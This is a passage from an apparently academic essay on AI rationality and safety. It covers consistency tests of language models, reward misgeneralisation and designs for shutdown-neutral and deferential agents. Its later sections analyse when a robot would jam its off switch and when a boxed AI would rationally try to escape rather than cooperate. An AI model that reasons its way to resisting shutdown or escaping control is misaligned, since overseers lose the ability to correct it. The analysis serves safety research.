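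### Budgets, bets and old puzzles

Economists can test whether people's choices are consistent by watching what they buy as prices change, without asking about their preferences. Suppose a woman has £10. When coffee costs £1 a cup and tea costs £2, she buys two coffees and four teas. When the prices are reversed, she buys four coffees and two teas. Each time, the other combination would have cost only £8, leaving £2 for more drinks, so no utility function that values more drinks can explain both choices. Economists would give her an efficiency score of 0.8, because each time she could have bought the other combination for 80% of the money.

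In *Revealed Rationality*, Andrews (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Yiting Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 tasks of this kind about risk, time, sharing and food. Its average score was above 0.997 in all four, higher than people's in similar experiments. But Andrews points out that each task involved only two goods and fairly few budgets. A very simple rule can also get a perfect score. Someone who always spends half her money on each good never contradicts herself, even if she doesn't weigh anything up.

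Models did worse in other early tests. In 2024, Olivia Macmillan-Scott and Mirco Musolesi gave seven models puzzles from psychological research on human bias. The models often gave wrong answers, but many of their mistakes were unlike the usual human ones, and their answers changed from one attempt to the next. *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them* (2024) describes how ChatGPT failed to treat two logically equivalent statements as equivalent, which means a bookmaker could have sold it bets that were sure to lose.

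More recent models rarely make the mistake that most people made about Linda, which was to judge her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. *OptimismBench* (2026) includes 50 items that test for this error. In English, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini Flash 3 never made it, while Claude Haiku 4.5 made it 5% of the time and Mistral Large 10%.

The same models did much worse on a less famous check, which tested whether their estimates moved in the expected direction as the size of a cause increased. Between 28% and 33% of the English comparisons went the wrong way, as did 47% of Gemini's in Japanese. Such reversals don't strictly violate the laws of probability, since more of something can have less effect, but nothing in those laws explains why the rate should depend on the language. The models may have learned to avoid the conjunction error partly because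 so many books and websites explain it.

Models can also still be exploited. Andrews cites 2025 work by Alina Chadwick and colleagues, who built Dutch books and money pumps against language models. In the same year, Daniel Paleka and colleagues tested whether models' forecasts of logically related events were consistent, and found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reason at length before answering. The more consistent forecasters were also more accurate.

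Reasoning does seem to help models follow von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) covers all four, and Andrews reports that violations were widespread but that models that did more reasoning broke the axioms much less often. He also mentions a 2025 study in which assigning a model a role, such as biotechnology expert, made its budget choices considerably less consistent.

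The stakes in the main experiments were imaginary. GPT-4o's choices didn't determine whether it got a kayak, and its ratings of applicants didn't affect whether anyone was hired. This matters because people make Allais-style choices mostly when the prizes are large and hypothetical. The difference between real and imaginary stakes may matter less for a language model, which receives text either way. But an agent with a real budget can stop when its balance falls, while a model that answers isolated questions gets no feedback on what its last answer cost.

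### Copying a crowd

*We Shouldn't Expect AI to Ever be Fully Rational*, an online essay from the early days of GPT-4, argues that we should expect language models to be inconsistent because of how they learn. Developers first train a model to predict the next word of existing text. A model that learns chess this way is given a position and predicts the player's next move. A correct prediction earns the same reward whether the player won or lost. The essay concludes that nothing in this training gives the model a utility function, and that it "might just do things" without wanting anything. If the model seems to pursue goals, the essay argues, it is imitating goal-seeking behavior it has seen in text.

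The essay warns that a model could stop imitating a rational person and start imitating someone else, such as a person who loses his temper after an insult. Such a model could be very good at carrying out a plan that it had no good reason to adopt. The essay doesn't claim that rationality learned through imitation is fake.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026) gives a mathematical version of this worry. Suppose people who write in one format, such as a particular language, affirm some claim 60% of the time, while people who write in another affirm it 40% of the time. A language model that predicts text perfectly will reproduce both figures. A trader can then use the second format to buy from the model, for 40 cents, a bet that pays \$1 if the claim is true, sell it back for 60 cents in the first format, and keep 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. Both answers predict the text correctly,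 because the format is evidence of who is writing. But when somebody questions the model, that person chooses the format, so it is no evidence of whether the claim is true.

One reader of the essay doubted that language models only imitate, because writers often give the result of their reasoning without the steps. To predict that result, a model needs some way of working it out, which needn't resemble the writer's. The author agreed that models were becoming more rational, but saw no guarantee that their irrational failures would disappear before they became as capable as people.

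The claim that nothing in training measures success is out of date. The paper also allowed, in a footnote, that later stages of training might change things, and they have. Developers now use a great deal of reinforcement learning on tasks where they can check the result, such as whether a program runs or a calculation is right. A model trained this way to win at chess gets a different reward for losing than for winning.

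The change makes models more likely to be consistent where inconsistency would reduce their reward, but it doesn't give them a utility function over everything. For example, rewarding a model for writing working programs doesn't determine whether it prefers horses or kayaks.

### Goldstein's argument

Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, makes the strongest claim about imitation. He is a philosopher, and he argues that any system that picks its words by their probability is bound to be exploitable, however much its developers scale it up. Suppose a model spreads its probability over four rankings of the actions A, B and C:

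| Ranking | Probability |
|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.4 |
| B, C, A | 0.2 |
| C, A, B | 0.2 |
| C, B, A | 0.2 |

If we ask the model to choose between A and B, its most likely answer is A, because the rankings that put A higher have a total probability of 0.6. The same calculation, which is like counting the company board's majority votes, makes it most likely to pick B over C and C over A. A trader could charge it a small fee for each swap around this cycle.

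A model that always gives its likeliest answer can also accept bets that together lose money whatever happens. Suppose events A and B can't both happen, and the model considers three hypotheses about their chances. It gives a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that A has a 30% chance and B a 40% chance, 0.3 to 10% and 20%, and 0.3 to 20% and 10%. Its likeliest answers are then 30% for A and 40% for B. But its likeliest answer for "A or B" is also 30%, because the last two hypotheses both give that figure and have a total probability of 0.6. At these prices, it will pay \$30 and \$40 for separate \$100 bets on A and B, and sell a \$100 bet on "A or B" for \$30, losing \$40 whatever happens. It could avoid this loss by averaging the hypotheses, weighted by their probabilities, which gives 21% for A, 25% for B and 46% for "A or B".

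These examples show that such a model can be incoherent. To show that every language model must be, Goldstein needs the model's probability to stay spread across different rankings. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the model's most likely answers all follow that ranking and no cycle arises. He expects the spread to persist because text is varied and training penalises extreme predictions. But models predict some words with near certainty when the preceding text determines what comes next.

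Goldstein sets aside later training in a footnote because, he says, it doesn't change the basic architecture. I think this is the weakest step in his argument. His examples depend on the probabilities as well as the architecture, and later training changes the probabilities. A developer could train a model to average the hypotheses and then put nearly all its probability on "21%". The most likely word can still be the result of an expected utility calculation.

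He replies in part that this would break the link between the model's probabilities and the meaning of the sentences, and make the model worse at predicting text. That matters if the aim is to predict text, but much less to a company that wants good forecasts or a reliable purchasing agent.

Goldstein also concedes that his results may not apply within a single conversation. A model that can read its earlier answers can choose later ones to match, so he suggests that each conversation might contain a coherent agent even if the underlying model does not. He compares this to McClennen's resolute chooser, who sticks to a plan. Thornley's rule protects the owner of the egg in the same way.

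He hopes that people could use money pumps to drain the resources of an AI system that had turned against them. This would work only if the system considered each offer without regard to earlier trades. A record of those trades would let it notice its losses, and anyone who gave it money to manage would want it to keep such a record.

Some randomness would remain, because chatbots usually sample their answers instead of always giving the most likely one. Goldstein's argument may therefore succeed against the literal ideal, which requires that an agent never make a mistake. But whether machines will come closer to the ideal than humans do depends on how often they make mistakes, which Goldstein suggests measuring and comparing with the human rate.

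### Human text or training for success

If models inherit their inconsistencies from human writing, their mistakes should resemble ours, and models that imitate us better should reproduce those mistakes more closely. If training for success removes inconsistencies, it should remove them first on tasks where they lower the score.

In *Utility Engineering*, the more capable models looked more human and less like the ideal agent when choosing between money now and money later, which fits inheritance well. Mazeika and colleagues offered models \$1,000 now or a different sum after a delay of up to five years. In the more capable models, the value of the delayed money followed a *hyperbolic* curve more closely, as it does in people. Such a curve falls steeply at first and then flattens, which can reverse a choice. If a sum delayed by $t$ months is worth $1/(1+0.1t)$ of its face value, \$1,000 now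 beats \$1,050 next month, which is worth only \$955. But \$1,050 in 25 months is worth \$300, and beats \$1,000 in 24 months, which is worth \$294. Someone who discounts this way may plan to wait and then change her mind when the time comes.

But what people write can differ from how they choose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* compares models with a large collection of real human decisions. When asked to predict or imitate people's choices, models such as GPT-4o gave more rational answers than people had. One possible reason is that people write more about their reasons than about their lapses, and that textbooks print the Linda problem along with its solution. A model that imitated text perfectly could therefore be more consistent than the people who wrote it.

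Training text may partly shape both what models prefer and how consistently they prefer it. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' utilities were more alike among larger models, and suggested that this was because developers train them on much of the same text.

The clearest evidence that training can make models more consistent comes from forecasting. According to Andrews, Nikhil Chandak and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward a model for predicting events accurately. Its forecasts also became more consistent with one another, although the training did not reward consistency. This is better evidence than a comparison of large and small models, which differ in many ways besides how much their developers trained them for success.

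Training on a small set of examples can replace many of the preferences that a model presumably acquired from text and earlier training. Mazeika and colleagues simulated an assembly of American citizens and trained a small Llama model on its votes. The model's agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73% to 91%.

These results suggest that models start with whatever mixture of views their training text contains, and that training makes them consistent mainly where inconsistency is penalised. Omohundro similarly said that animals keep their flaws until their surroundings expose them. Andrews proposes that developers expose models' flaws deliberately, by generating any number of artificial bets and budgets and penalising a model whenever its answers conflict. Developers would not need to know which answers are right. He adds that a model could pass every such test and still have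 a terrible utility function.

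## Whether AI designers aim at ideal rationality, and whether they should

Andrews's proposal to penalise conflicting answers follows a long tradition of holding that engineers should build rational agents. For decades, the standard textbook defined good design in those terms. Developers now build their systems without starting from a utility function, and several researchers argue that aiming for ideal rationality was a mistake.

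### The textbook agent

Since the 1990s, many students have learned AI from *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. Naudé quotes its definition of the field as the study of agents that receive "percepts" (sensory inputs) from their surroundings and perform actions. Each agent implements a function that takes everything it has perceived so far and returns an action. Both a thermostat and a chess program fit this definition.

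Russell and Norvig judge agents by a *performance measure*, a standard the designer chooses for scoring what happens. A rational agent takes the action it expects to score highest, given what it has perceived and the knowledge its designer built in. It can still score poorly because it is unlucky or ignorant.

Their example of a robot vacuum cleaner shows how much depends on the measure. If the designer scores the robot by how much dirt it picks up, its best plan is to clean the floor, tip the dirt out, and clean again. That plan is rational given the score, but the designer chose the wrong measure. They advise scoring the robot on how clean the floor is.

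Russell and Norvig knew that perfect rationality usually takes too much computation, and Russell worked on bounded optimality to find a standard that machines can meet. For a long time, though, they assumed that the designer could write down the right performance measure. They dropped this assumption in the fourth edition of their textbook (2020), which allows for machines that are unsure what people want.

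### *Machina economicus*

The computer scientists David Parkes and Michael Wellman stated the aim more bluntly in *Economic reasoning and artificial intelligence* (2015). They wrote that AI researchers were trying to construct a synthetic *homo economicus*, which they named *machina economicus*.

Parkes and Wellman then mostly asked what rules should govern an economy of rational machines if researchers manage to build them, or come close enough for the description to be useful. Economists have designed many institutions that work well when everyone is rational. In a second-price auction, for example, the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. If an advertising slot is worth £1 to a bidder and she bids 70p against a rival's 80p, she misses a slot she could have had for 80p. If she bids £1.20 against a rival's £1.10, she wins but pays £1.10, which is 10p too much. Her best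 bid is always £1, but people in experiments often bid more than the item is worth to them. Software can bid the true value, so Parkes and Wellman thought such designs might suit machines better than people.

Parkes did not expect the machines to be fully rational. In an interview for Harvard SEAS's *The unintended consequences of rationality*, he gave the example of a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, which researchers had effectively solved. He described their program as perfectly rational within that game, but solving it had taken decades. He thought perfect rationality would almost surely remain out of reach in many complex real-world settings, so *machina economicus* might need its own economic theories. He also warned that a car told to get into the city as quickly as possible might run red lights after calculating its chances of getting caught.

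Parkes and Wellman set out an aim and some of its consequences, but left open how close anyone would get to it and who would choose the objectives. They also couldn't know which engineering methods would succeed, and a field can aim at rational agents for decades and then build its most capable systems by other means.

### Training a network

A language model is a neural network, a large collection of adjustable numbers. A training program changes these numbers a little at a time to improve the network's score on a measure its designers chose. In that sense, at least, the training program is built to maximise something. But nobody writes a utility function into the resulting network or can read one off by inspecting it.

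An outsider may still find it useful to describe a network as a maximiser. Naudé cites a study of 200 image-recognition networks by Kunal Pattanayak and Vikram Krishnamurthy. They treated each network as if it maximised utility minus a penalty for acquiring information, and their predictions of how well the networks would classify images were more than 94% accurate. This is another "as if" use of the theory, and it doesn't show that the networks weigh utility against such a penalty.

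Expected utility does enter one common training method, but as an assumption about people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the second network rates highly. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, explain that such methods usually treat the person as approximately rational, so that the probability of choosing an option $c$ is

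$$P(c)\propto \exp\big(\beta\,\mathbb{E}[U(c)]\big)$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably she picks what she likes best. If $\beta$ is 0, she chooses at random. If $\beta$ is 1 and one answer is worth 2 units more to her than the other, she picks it 88% of the time.

We can't use the formula to infer what somebody values unless we assume something about how rational she is. If we reverse the signs of both $\beta$ and $U$, their product stays the same. A woman who usually picks the answer she likes better therefore makes the same choices as a woman with opposite tastes who usually picks the answer she likes less. Developers sensibly assume that $\beta$ is positive, but her choices alone don't establish it. The comparisons are also narrow, because a person who judges how well an answer follows an instruction hasn't said whether acting on it would make the world better.

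Even a perfect reward might not become the network's goal, as Levine warned. In 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this with a video game called CoinRun. They trained an agent by rewarding it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent often dodged the obstacles skilfully but ran past the coin to the end. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward throughout training, so the reward did not favour the goal the researchers intended.

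A developer who wanted to build an ideal maximiser of a particular utility function would face the same difficulty. She could reward results that the function ranks highly, but the network might learn something else that produced those results in training.

### Training and natural selection

Training is more like evolution than like Omohundro's self-repairing machine, because it corrects only behaviour that lowers the score in situations that come up during training. The agent that ran past the coin was in a situation its training had not covered.

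Simulators don't remove this problem. In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) notes that a self-driving car can learn to avoid simulated pedestrians, but no simulation includes everything that matters on a real street. Some habits that worked in the simulation will fail outside it.

But developers have foresight, which evolution lacks. Once they suspect that an agent has learned to move to the right, they can scatter coins around the level and keep training. They can also test the system in situations that have never occurred. Training therefore falls between evolution and Omohundro's machine. Like the machine, developers can find and correct a flaw before it does any harm in the world, but only if they think to test for it.

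In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich examine the comparison with evolution in more detail. They reply to Dan Hendrycks, who argued in 2023 that AI systems will undergo natural selection. Natural selection requires only that individuals vary, that some leave more descendants than others, and that descendants inherit the traits responsible. Hendrycks held that AI development in a competitive economy meets these conditions, and that the systems that spread will be those that best look after themselves.

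Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development may meet the conditions, but point out that a process can meet them to different degrees. Animals inherit mostly from their parents and evolve mostly through small changes, while AI companies borrow ideas from rivals' models and sometimes throw out a design and start again. Most importantly, people choose which systems to keep and have some idea of what a change will do. Domestication is the better comparison, because a farmer also decides which animals breed and can choose the docile ones. Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that AIs that "go feral" and reproduce without human supervision would compete much more as wild animals do.

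Whether machines become more rational depends partly on what training selects for. Training favours whatever behaviour earns a high score, and that behaviour need not be consistent. If raters prefer confident answers, a model can learn to sound certain about claims that contradict each other.

### How far AI now designs AI

The comparison with evolution would matter less if machines had taken over the work of redesigning themselves, and they do a rapidly growing share of it. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published by the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, presents an index of how much of the company's research and development its Claude models perform. The index uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, the AI does large pieces of work under close direction.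 At level 4, it "leads", doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, but none was at level 5.

Anthropic used its own models to produce these figures. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the company drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. If that model set levels too high, the true share is below 26%.

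The share of tasks is also a poor measure of speed. By June 2026, Claude was writing about 80% of Anthropic's code, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes how human review had become the bottleneck. If writing code takes half of a project's time, and AI makes that half ten times faster while the other half takes as long as before, the project takes 55% of its original time, so it goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

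The best outside evidence on speed comes from METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports METR's finding that the models' benchmark scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Faster growth in computing power for training did not explain this. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated, on average, that AI made them about 12 times as productive. The gap between 12 and 1.9 suggests either that people overestimate how much AI helps them or that most of the help goes into work that wasn't limiting the company's progress.

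According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80% of the speed-up to AI. This is the least certain of the figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. In a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but said publishing the details could help other developers speed up. He also noted METR's conclusion that AI can't yet independently make the most important contributions to training a model.

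Anthropic's assessment changed quickly. In August, the company did not think its models had reached the threshold in its safety policy for AI that doubles the pace of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the technical report that accompanied Claude Opus 5.5 in late September estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times.

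On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this decision on what it expects from future models and on its overall rate of progress, according to the filing quoted in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). In a report dated one day earlier on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said it did not consider that model to have met the threshold, though it was uncertain. At the end of the month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in an essay that AI could not yet build its own successor without human involvement, but might be able to soon. According to *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a report on the essay by the partisan website Freedom Bunker, Anthropic now keeps each new frontier model away from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work.

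These figures are strong evidence that AI systems are speeding up AI development, but much weaker evidence for the kind of self-improvement Omohundro described, in which a machine repairs its own conflicting preferences. Claude writes code and runs experiments that help people train a different network, and people still decide what that network should be good at. Benchmark scores can start rising twice as fast without anyone checking whether the new models have fewer circular preferences than the old ones.

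The figures fit Yudkowsky's version of the argument better, since it doesn't depend on whether the agent improves itself or someone else improves it. If AI doubles the speed at which developers find and remove mistakes that hurt performance, inconsistencies that lower scores should disappear sooner. Inconsistencies that don't lower scores may remain for many generations of models, unless someone decides to look for them.

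### Tools that are coherent only about their task

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that even developers who could make a machine fully coherent often shouldn't. Drawing on Thornley's work, they deny that rationality requires complete preferences, and they give two further reasons to leave a machine's preferences incomplete.

One reason not to give a machine a complete ranking of outcomes is faithfulness to the people it serves. A student may not yet be able to say whether she would rather become a doctor or a musician. An adviser program with a complete ranking has to treat one career as better, or both as exactly equal, and if it ranks medicine higher, it may steer her there before she has made up her mind. The other reason is safety, because a machine that ranks all possible futures has a stake in everything that affects which one occurs, including whether people switch it off.

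Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer machines that work like tools. A route planner, for example, searches until it finds a route or runs out of time. It may be perfectly coherent about routes, but it has no preferences about anything else and can't represent its own existence. In 2024 they could say that most AI systems were like this, but that is harder to say of the agents that companies now run. In August 2026, about 30,000 such agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform.

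A general-purpose assistant needs a different safeguard, because it understands the world beyond its current task. The obvious method is to score it separately on each task. Let $R(s,c)$ be its reward in state $s$ when the user has asked for task $c$. If the assistant cares about its total reward, its utility for a whole history is

$$U=\sum_{t} R(s_t,c_t).$$

If an assistant usually earns a reward of 0.9 for drafting an email and 0.5 for fixing a program, it gains 0.4 each time it persuades the user to ask for an email instead of a fix. The user wanted an assistant that would do whichever task she chose, but this one has an incentive to influence her choice.

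Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest removing this reason by having the assistant rank histories against each other only if the user sets the same tasks at the same times in each. The assistant would then prefer a well-fixed program to a badly fixed one, but have no preference between a history of fixing programs and a history of writing emails. Raising the reward for emails from 0.9 to 0.95 wouldn't create a preference, just as adding a dollar to the Fabergé egg didn't make it better than the wedding album.

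The main drawback is that nobody knows how to train such preferences into a large system, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues admit. A rival could also offer an assistant with a single ranking, which would make trade-offs between tasks without waiting for instructions. They reply to the general worry about competition by citing work by David Laibson and Leeat Yariv, which shows that competitive markets can protect people whose preferences break the axioms. If one trader tries to charge someone for a series of swaps that ends where it began, another can offer the same swaps for less. This helps with exploitation, but an assistant that nobody exploits can still lose customers to one that needs fewer instructions. Whether it does depends on how much customers want their software to decide for them.

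Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that coherence doesn't make preferences acceptable, since a swindler's preferences can be perfectly coherent. They propose that developers and the people affected agree on standards for each role a machine plays, much as we have different standards for doctors and accountants. This leaves a lot to negotiate, but so does choosing a utility function.

### Constraints that no benefit can outweigh

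Barrington proposes a simpler departure from the ideal, which is to forbid certain acts however much good they would do. He argues that if a machine decided to kill millions of people, it is far more likely that its goals had gone wrong than that it had correctly worked out that we wanted this. A rule against such acts would therefore nearly always improve its behaviour.

A designer could try to get the same result from a maximiser by giving it a false belief, for example that no benefit to other beings could ever be worth as much as humanity's survival. Barrington thinks that this would be fragile. A capable reasoner may discover that the belief is false. If its designers have made the belief unshakeable, it may instead draw further false conclusions from it. For example, it might decide that humans must be valuable because of their DNA, and replace them with something mindless that has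 the same DNA. A machine with a constraint needs no false beliefs, because it can think that an act would do enormous good and still refuse to do it.

In Barrington's model, a machine compares actions first by how badly it expects them to violate its duties, and uses expected value only to break ties. Applied exactly, this rule would stop the machine from ever driving to the shops, because every drive carries some risk of killing somebody. So the machine rounds the expected violation. If it rounds to the nearest tenth of a death, a 1% risk of killing one person counts as zero, and the machine can decide based on the benefits of the trip. A 1% risk of killing a thousand people is an expected ten deaths, so it stays forbidden.

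Rounding would allow a hundred separate acts that each carry a 1% risk of killing someone, even though together they have a 63% chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests the machine should round more finely as its past risks add up.

A machine like this violates Independence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver at Amber, with one of its hundred chambers loaded. If the next chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger kills her, but not pulling it leads to many other deaths. If the next chamber is empty, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Ronnie has a duty not to kill and no duty to save lives. He wouldn't pull the trigger if he knew the chamber was loaded, because no number of lives saved could justify killing her, or if he knew it was empty, because he would frighten her for nothing. But when he doesn't know, he rounds the 1% risk of killing her down to zero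 and pulls the trigger to save the others.

Barrington finds this plausible by the absolutist's own standards. But it has the odd consequence that Ronnie would have a reason to refuse to be told what was in the chamber, because he would then hold his fire whatever he learned. A designer might not want a powerful machine to avoid information about the harm it could do.

Training such a machine is also harder. Suppose a painkiller cures headaches but has a 50% chance of killing the patient. Ordinary reinforcement learning rewards an agent when the patient recovers and penalises it when the patient dies. Barrington would penalise the agent for prescribing the drug even when the patient recovers, which requires someone to estimate the risk of each act and not just observe the result. Alternatively, developers could train one network to propose plans and another to veto those that are too risky.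 Safety would then depend on the second network, since training would encourage the first to find harmful plans that the second fails to recognise.

Omohundro would expect a capable machine to discover that its constraints reduce the value it can achieve, and to remove them. Barrington answers that this assumes the machine is rewarded only for outcomes. If training penalises forbidden acts however well they turn out, the machine gets more reward by obeying, and nothing in training pushes it towards pure maximisation. This is a good answer about training, although, as the coin experiment showed, a machine may not adopt the reward it was trained on. The answer also doesn't address competition between developers. A company whose machine rejects profitable plans may lose business to one whose machine accepts them, unless the law or customers also penalise those plans.

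### An agent with no stake in staying on

Thornley, who criticised the coherence theorems, has proposed using gaps in an agent's preferences to make it willing to be shut down. Imagine a robot that collects coins for up to ten minutes and has an off switch that someone may press after five. It can spend one coin at the start to jam the switch, which makes an early shutdown less likely. (The numbers are illustrative.)

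| | Coins if shut down at 5 minutes | Coins if it runs for 10 | Chance of early shutdown | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 4 | 8 | 50% | 6.0 |
| Jams the switch | 3 | 7 | 10% | 6.6 |

A robot that maximises the expected number of coins will jam the switch. Thornley's robot prefers more coins to fewer only between runs of the same length. It has no preference between a five-minute run and a ten-minute run, however many coins each brings. It also follows a rule against choosing an option that is worse for every possible length of run. Jamming the switch gives it three coins instead of four if the run is short, and seven instead of eight if the run is long, so it leaves the switch alone. It would still work hard to collect coins.

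In 2024, Thornley and colleagues described a way to train this. Their agents played many short games in small grid worlds and could choose how long each game lasted. The reward shrank whenever an agent repeated a length, so the best strategy was to vary the lengths at random and collect as many coins as possible for each length. The agents learned to do roughly that. These agents and their grid worlds are far simpler than a language model that runs a company's software.

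Such a robot may neglect its own upkeep. If a flat battery counts as a shutdown, the robot has no reason to spend a coin on recharging. Its designers would have to define shutdown narrowly enough to exclude flat batteries but broadly enough to include everything people might do to stop it.

Competition could be a serious problem, because a robot that jams its switch averages more coins. If people chose which robots to copy by coins alone, the jammers would spread. But the people who copy the robots also own the switch, and they can reject any robot that tampers with it, as farmers can refuse to breed from an animal that bites. This protection depends on people noticing the tampering, and it would disappear if robots began to copy themselves.

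### Machines that don't know their objective

Russell's solution keeps expected utility maximisation but changes the machine's objective. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argues that designers should stop giving machines fixed objectives. He proposes that the machine should try to satisfy people's preferences while remaining uncertain what they are, and treat people's behaviour as evidence of those preferences.

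Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues showed in 2017 why such a machine might let people switch it off. Suppose it is considering an action whose value to its user is $U$, which she knows and it doesn't. It can act at once, do nothing, or propose the action and let her stop it. If she stops it exactly when $U$ is negative, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)]\;\geq\;\max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0).$$

The left side is the value of letting the user decide, and the right side is the value of the better of the other two options. For instance, an assistant might think a holiday has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the user and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Booking it has an expected value of 2, and doing nothing has a value of 0. If the assistant lets her decide, she accepts the good holiday and stops the bad one, which is worth 6 on average. An assistant that maximises expected utility therefore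 leaves the decision to her.

But this depends on her judgment. If she makes the wrong decision a fraction $q$ of the time, letting her decide is worth $6-10q$, which falls below 2 once she errs more than 40% of the time. The assistant also becomes less deferential as it learns. When it is 99% sure that she would like the holiday, booking is worth 9.8 and letting her decide is worth $9.9-10q$, so it will consult her only if she errs less than 1% of the time. A machine that wrongly became certain of her wishes would stop consulting her when she most needed to correct it.

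The machine also has to infer people's preferences from their behavior, so it needs assumptions about how rational they are. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people's preferences are often incomplete and change over time. If the user hasn't decided between medicine and music, there may be no fact about her utility function for the machine to discover.

Russell's machine is itself a maximiser, so the claim that competition favours maximisers isn't an objection to it. Its commercial disadvantage is that asking people what they want takes time. Customers may prefer an assistant that books a holiday without consulting them, as long as it is usually right, and they will notice when it isn't. They have less reason to pay for caution that protects somebody else. A passenger in Parkes's hurried car might be glad if it never asked about red lights, since people crossing the road would bear most of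 the risk.

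## Whether the danger to humans depends on rational machines

Omohundro ends his argument by inferring that rational machines would endanger people. His chess robot robs people at cash machines because money helps it win games. To be a threat, the robot needs a goal that robbery serves and enough skill to get away with it, and robbing people has to work better than asking them for money. A perfectly rational machine might fail any of these conditions.

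In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Tarsney (2025) adds conditions about the designers. They must be unable to tell, before releasing a machine, whether training has removed any tendency to seek power. This assumes that intelligence doesn't bring good goals with it and that it is hard to give a machine the goals you want. Tarsney defends neither assumption and isn't sure how much weight to give the argument as a whole.

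### When a machine would do better by fighting

Shulman (2010) argues in *Omohundro's "basic AI drives" and catastrophic risks* that a machine has little reason to bargain if it could certainly defeat humanity. If it might lose, it has less reason to start a fight, because it would risk whatever people would have given it for cooperating.

Let $W$ be the machine's utility if it fights and wins, $L$ its utility if it fights and loses, and $C$ its utility if it cooperates. If its chance of winning is $p$, it does better by fighting only when

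$$p>\frac{C-L}{W-L}.$$

In *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, a talk on joint work with Shulman, Salamon gives the example of an AI that is confined to a box and thinks an escape attempt has an 80% chance of success. Suppose, for illustration, that escaping would get it 100 units of resources, failing would get it none, and people offer it 10 units to stay and work for them. If every unit is worth the same to the machine, it should try to escape, because 80% of 100 is far more than 10. But if the first 10 units would give it 90% of the utility it could get from all 100, it should stay, because a certain 90% of that utility is better than an 80% chance of all of it.

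The second machine is risk-averse about resources. Shulman argues in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique* that nearly all utility functions lead to some risk aversion of this kind, and that designers could deliberately increase it. Omohundro's robot might be an exception if doubling its resources always doubled the number of games it could win.

Risk aversion protects people only up to a point. If the second machine's chance of escape rose to 95%, it would leave. It would also leave at 80% if it expected people to break their promise half the time, because staying would then be worth only 0.45. Shulman's proposal therefore depends on people making credible offers before a machine becomes too powerful to need them.

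Within those limits, rationality makes a machine safer, because threats and offers influence an agent that weighs its odds and acts accordingly. A machine that badly overestimated its chances might start a fight it was almost certain to lose, and people could get hurt while stopping it.

### Whether most goals favour power

Tarsney asks what we can predict about a machine if we know that it maximises expected utility but know nothing about its goals. He defines power as the range of outcomes, or of probabilities of outcomes, that an agent can bring about. He imagines an agent whose utility function is generated at random, so that it is no more likely to favour one outcome than another.

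Suppose such an agent must choose between two doors. The first lets it choose outcome A or B, and the second lets it choose A, B or C. If C is its favourite, it takes the second door. If not, the doors are equally good and it picks one at random. Since each outcome is equally likely to be its favourite, it takes the second door with probability 1/3 + (2/3 × 1/2) = 2/3. Money or computing power might be a more general advantage than an extra option, raising an agent's chance of success whatever it wanted. Tarsney proves that, if so, an agent with any preferences at all would almost certainly choose to have more.

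Survival fits this pattern too. An agent that stays switched on can usually choose to do nothing, which is all it could do if someone switched it off, so staying on gives it at least as many options.

But real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, and then there may be no answer to which option gives more power. Tarsney illustrates this with two abilities. With four possible outcomes, one ability lets an agent strike out any outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. Which is better depends on how easily the agent is pleased:

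| Agent's utilities | Expected utility if it strikes one out | Expected utility if it favours one |
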